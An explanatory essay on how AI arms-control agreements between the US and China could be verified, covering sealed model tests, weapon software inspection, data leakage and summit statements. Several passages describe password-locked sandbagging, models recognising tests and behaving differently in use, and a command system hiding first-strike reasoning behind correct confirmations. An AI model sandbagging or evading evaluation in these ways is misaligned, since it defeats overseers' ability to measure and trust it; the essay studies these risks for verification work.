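Computing on private data makes such tests possible. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown how organisations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on data that none of them reveals to the others, as Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes. Under a treaty, a test could go as follows:

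1. The host commits to the weights of a model, using the same fingerprint that appears in its training or service records.
2. The inspector commits to a set of questions and a way of marking the answers.
3. Both sides review the program that will load the model, ask the questions and mark the answers.
4. They run it in a protected machine, which checks both sets of files against the commitments.
5. The machine releases the agreed result and erases everything else.

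If the result is a pass or a fail, the inspector learns one bit. A score out of 1,000 gives at most about ten bits, while a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each contains about 16 trillion. The host needs to review the program to make sure the inspector can't use the questions to extract part of the model through the score.

The inspector also has secrets to protect. Harack points out that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A host that had seen the questions could train its model to pass them without changing anything else. Harack thinks confidential computing on today's chips is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a very secure data centre that both sides oversee, where a machine would check the host's data against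 commitments made during the original computation.

A host facing a limit on dangerous capabilities has a strong incentive to make its model do badly on tests. It could train the model to answer questions about viruses wrongly unless the prompt contains a secret password. Asking more questions wouldn't help an inspector who doesn't know the password. A better countermeasure is to have the machine briefly retrain a copy of the model on correct answers and then repeat the test. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that a few good examples were often enough to restore abilities hidden this way. The retrained copy would never leave the machine, so the method would not expose the weights, but it would make the test longer and the program harder to review.

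A model may also recognise a test without help from its owner. In a study listed by METR in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This matters most for a rule about behaviour, because a model that suspects a trap may behave well during the test and differently in use, much like malware that stays inactive until it has left the researchers' sandbox.

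Tests also cannot easily put an upper limit on what a strong model can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. If a treaty had set the limit at 24 hours, nobody could have told whether the model exceeded it. New tasks can narrow the range, but someone has to write them before each new generation of models arrives.

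Tests can also miss abilities that succeed only rarely. If a model produces a working attack once in 1,000 tries, a test with 300 tries will miss it 74% of the time. Someone with a data centre can keep trying. Nor can a test cover an ability that nobody has thought of. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI expects further abilities to appear as losses approach 0.7, but it does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

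A test can prove much more firmly that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. Testing should also begin before training ends. Daley warns that if the other side detects a prohibited run only after the host has trained and copied the model, it learns about the run but gets no advance warning. At agreed points during the run, inspectors could test the snapshots that the host would already be saving for reruns.

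### An AI inside a weapon

Testing a model in a data centre would not show what the same model can do inside a drone. Many proposals for AI arms control, such as a rule that only a human may decide to use force, concern AI inside weapons. Because any software left unexamined might hide an AI program that controls the gun, experts often assumed that inspectors would need access to all of a weapon's software, which no army is likely to allow.

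*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes inspecting only the relevant parts of a system. A drone, for example, has separate subsystems for navigation, communication, targeting and firing. The host would make some of them transparent, as "verification zones", and keep the rest closed, as "quarantine zones". Inspectors would assume that every closed zone contains AI.

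To check that only a human can fire the drone's weapons, inspectors would read the firing subsystem's code and trace where its commands come from. The drone passes if every command comes from a human operator's control through transparent parts, and fails if a command can arrive from a closed zone, because an AI might have sent it. The operating system and the weights of any model on board would stay closed. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and check which subsystems they connect to.

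This resembles the inspection of covered warheads under New START, since inspectors establish something about the whole object from the few parts they may examine. But the host would have to let inspectors examine part of a weapon that it may have to use against their country. Seeing the code that fires a missile may also show them how to stop it from firing.

Software is also much easier to change than a missile's front section. A crew could load a different program after the inspectors had gone. Mittelsteadt suggests recording a hash of the approved code so that a later visit would reveal a change, though a host with enough warning could put the old code back. He also suggests a device that looks for unusual patterns in the faint radio emissions from a running computer. Spies have used the same kind of emissions to reconstruct what was on a computer screen, so a host would worry about what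 else the device could pick up. Mittelsteadt presents these methods as starting points for engineers and doesn't settle whether they are practical.

A drone could pass inspection even if the soldier who controls its firing command presses the button whenever the AI recommends a target. Inspectors can trace the wire to a person, but they can't measure how much thought that person gave to the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA for *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the rules clearly define which decisions humans must make.

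A rule about how a military model behaves would be harder still to verify. Help Net Security describes simulations in which researchers gave five older models, including GPT-4, the role of national leaders, and all five tended to escalate conflicts. It also warns that a command system could send the correct confirmations to its allies while its hidden reasoning moved towards a first strike. Inspecting the weapon's wiring would not reveal this, so inspectors would have to test the model itself, which is difficult because the model may recognise the test.

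### What narrow data gives away

Inspections with fewer intrusions may still expose as many secrets. Daley argues that inspectors can use the same AI tools that help them find a prohibited run to draw unrelated conclusions from harmless-looking compliance data.

Suppose a laboratory reports each week what percentage of its chips were used for training. The figure stays near 20% for months, jumps to 85%, and falls back 11 weeks later. A rival can infer when the laboratory finished a large model and, after a few such cycles, how often it trains one. Sudden dips may show how reliable its chips are. By combining the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and equipment deliveries, the rival could learn more, including how quickly the state could mobilise its computing in a crisis. The host must also consider what a better AI system might infer from the stored reports in five years.

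Daley's answer is a requirement he calls filterability, which extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from a single instrument to a whole inspection system. The evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else, and the host must be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on. Under his proposal, the joint technical body would state in advance what each method can reveal beyond compliance, test what leaks when inspectors ask repeatedly or combine the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone keeps the records.

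How much a report can reveal depends heavily on its form. A weekly whole-number percentage can carry up to about 350 bits a year. A monthly statement of whether the host is under its limit carries at most 12 bits a year, and no analyst, human or AI, can extract more than that from the statements themselves. The statements could still help a rival choose between two theories it had formed from other sources. As Daley concedes, filterability can't prevent this, because a treaty doesn't control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

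His own reference case also limits how much a filter could hide. It requires each side to declare its large training runs in advance, which deliberately reveals their timing. A filter could protect smaller experiments, the model's design and the reasons for an outage, but a state that wants to conceal the schedule of its largest runs would not want this agreement.

Daley fears a self-reinforcing cycle in which a host that worries about leaks provides less data, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the deal then cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban talks, in which opponents argued that a cheat could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions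 about the rock, the construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out.

The same argument could arise over compute, because someone can always describe a cleverer way to split up a run. Daley proposes that experts from both sides test such evasions against agreed assumptions and publish how confident they are, without publishing instructions for cheating. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group is a good precedent for doing technical work before a political agreement, but AI researchers would have to work much faster.

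The feedback loop he warns of is plausible but has not been observed, since no AI agreement exists to test it. His warning is most convincing for methods that collect detailed data, such as utilisation logs, and weaker for a sealed test that releases one bit, because better analysis would give the inspector almost nothing extra. He notes that researchers have so far measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

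### Test beds or evaluators inside the laboratory

Much of the equipment needed for filterability does not exist. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical verification of AI. It wants the US government to set up a consortium with industry that would pay for prototypes, buy hardware for testing and build a fully verifiable data centre. A single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million, so most university laboratories cannot afford realistic tests.

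Its best idea is a competition with real incentives to cheat. Each team would run a small cluster, sign mock agreements on its use, and win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken one. The competition would come closer to treaty conditions than a demonstration in which everyone wants the equipment to work.

IFP also lists "AI inspectors" among the methods worth developing. An AI system would examine the host's secrets, answer the agreed question and then have its memory wiped. It could investigate much more flexibly than a fixed test, perhaps by following up a suspicious answer. But both governments would first have to trust the inspecting model, and either might fear that the other had trained it to overlook something. A flexible inspector is also harder to review in advance than a short program.

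The think tank argues for spending money now on the grounds that governments without such tools would have to resort to large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Its proposals are not neutral between the two countries, since it also recommends tighter controls on chip exports and more intelligence collection on Chinese data centres. It does so partly because no verification system works if the other side has large sites that nobody knows about. China would then be asked to register its chips with a government that is trying to restrict its supply, and Washington could use the register to see which chips had got past the controls.

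In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls placing evaluators inside AI companies the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished model, and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) included such evaluators among five principles for legislation and said that Anthropic had begun working with them.

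An evaluator inside a company can notice things that compute records don't contain, such as a change in how the company trains its models or an unreleased model that behaves badly. But trade secrets limit what even friendly evaluators can see. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies give evaluators less access than employees have because they have intellectual property to protect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the published report left out the analysis of what might slow it down and some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions about risk.

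If an American company withholds that much from the public after inviting an American evaluator, it is very unlikely to let a Chinese inspector work in its offices. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China as a separate step, and he acknowledges that verifying compliance would be a serious challenge. His evaluators could make American companies' promises more credible within the United States, while the equipment that IFP wants to fund is meant for parties that don't trust each other.

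The National Institute for Public Policy, another American think tank, rejects the whole approach. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, that countries compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it, and that arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons were not designed for such competition. This objection is strong against a low cap on chips, which would hold back hospitals and banks as well as armies. It is weaker against an agreement to declare large training runs, which would not limit how much either country could build.

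### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US and Chinese governments have said almost nothing in public about verification. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the short passage on AI that each government published after the September 2026 summit. Both passages promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, though the American version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version refers to AI. Neither mentions inspections, compute or access to models.

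The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went slightly further on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would need some shared testing methods before they could agree on a capability limit, so the exchange could be a useful start, but it would not oblige either side to let the other test its models.

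At Shenzhen nine days later, Trump said that he and Xi both thought minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When asked what those might be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The account of their understanding about military AI comes from Bessent, who said that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA did not find this understanding in any written statement from the talks. It would also be harder to verify than a rule about drones, because the decision to launch an operation is made in a headquarters, where there is no firing circuit to trace.

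Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. IFP still wants Washington to use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
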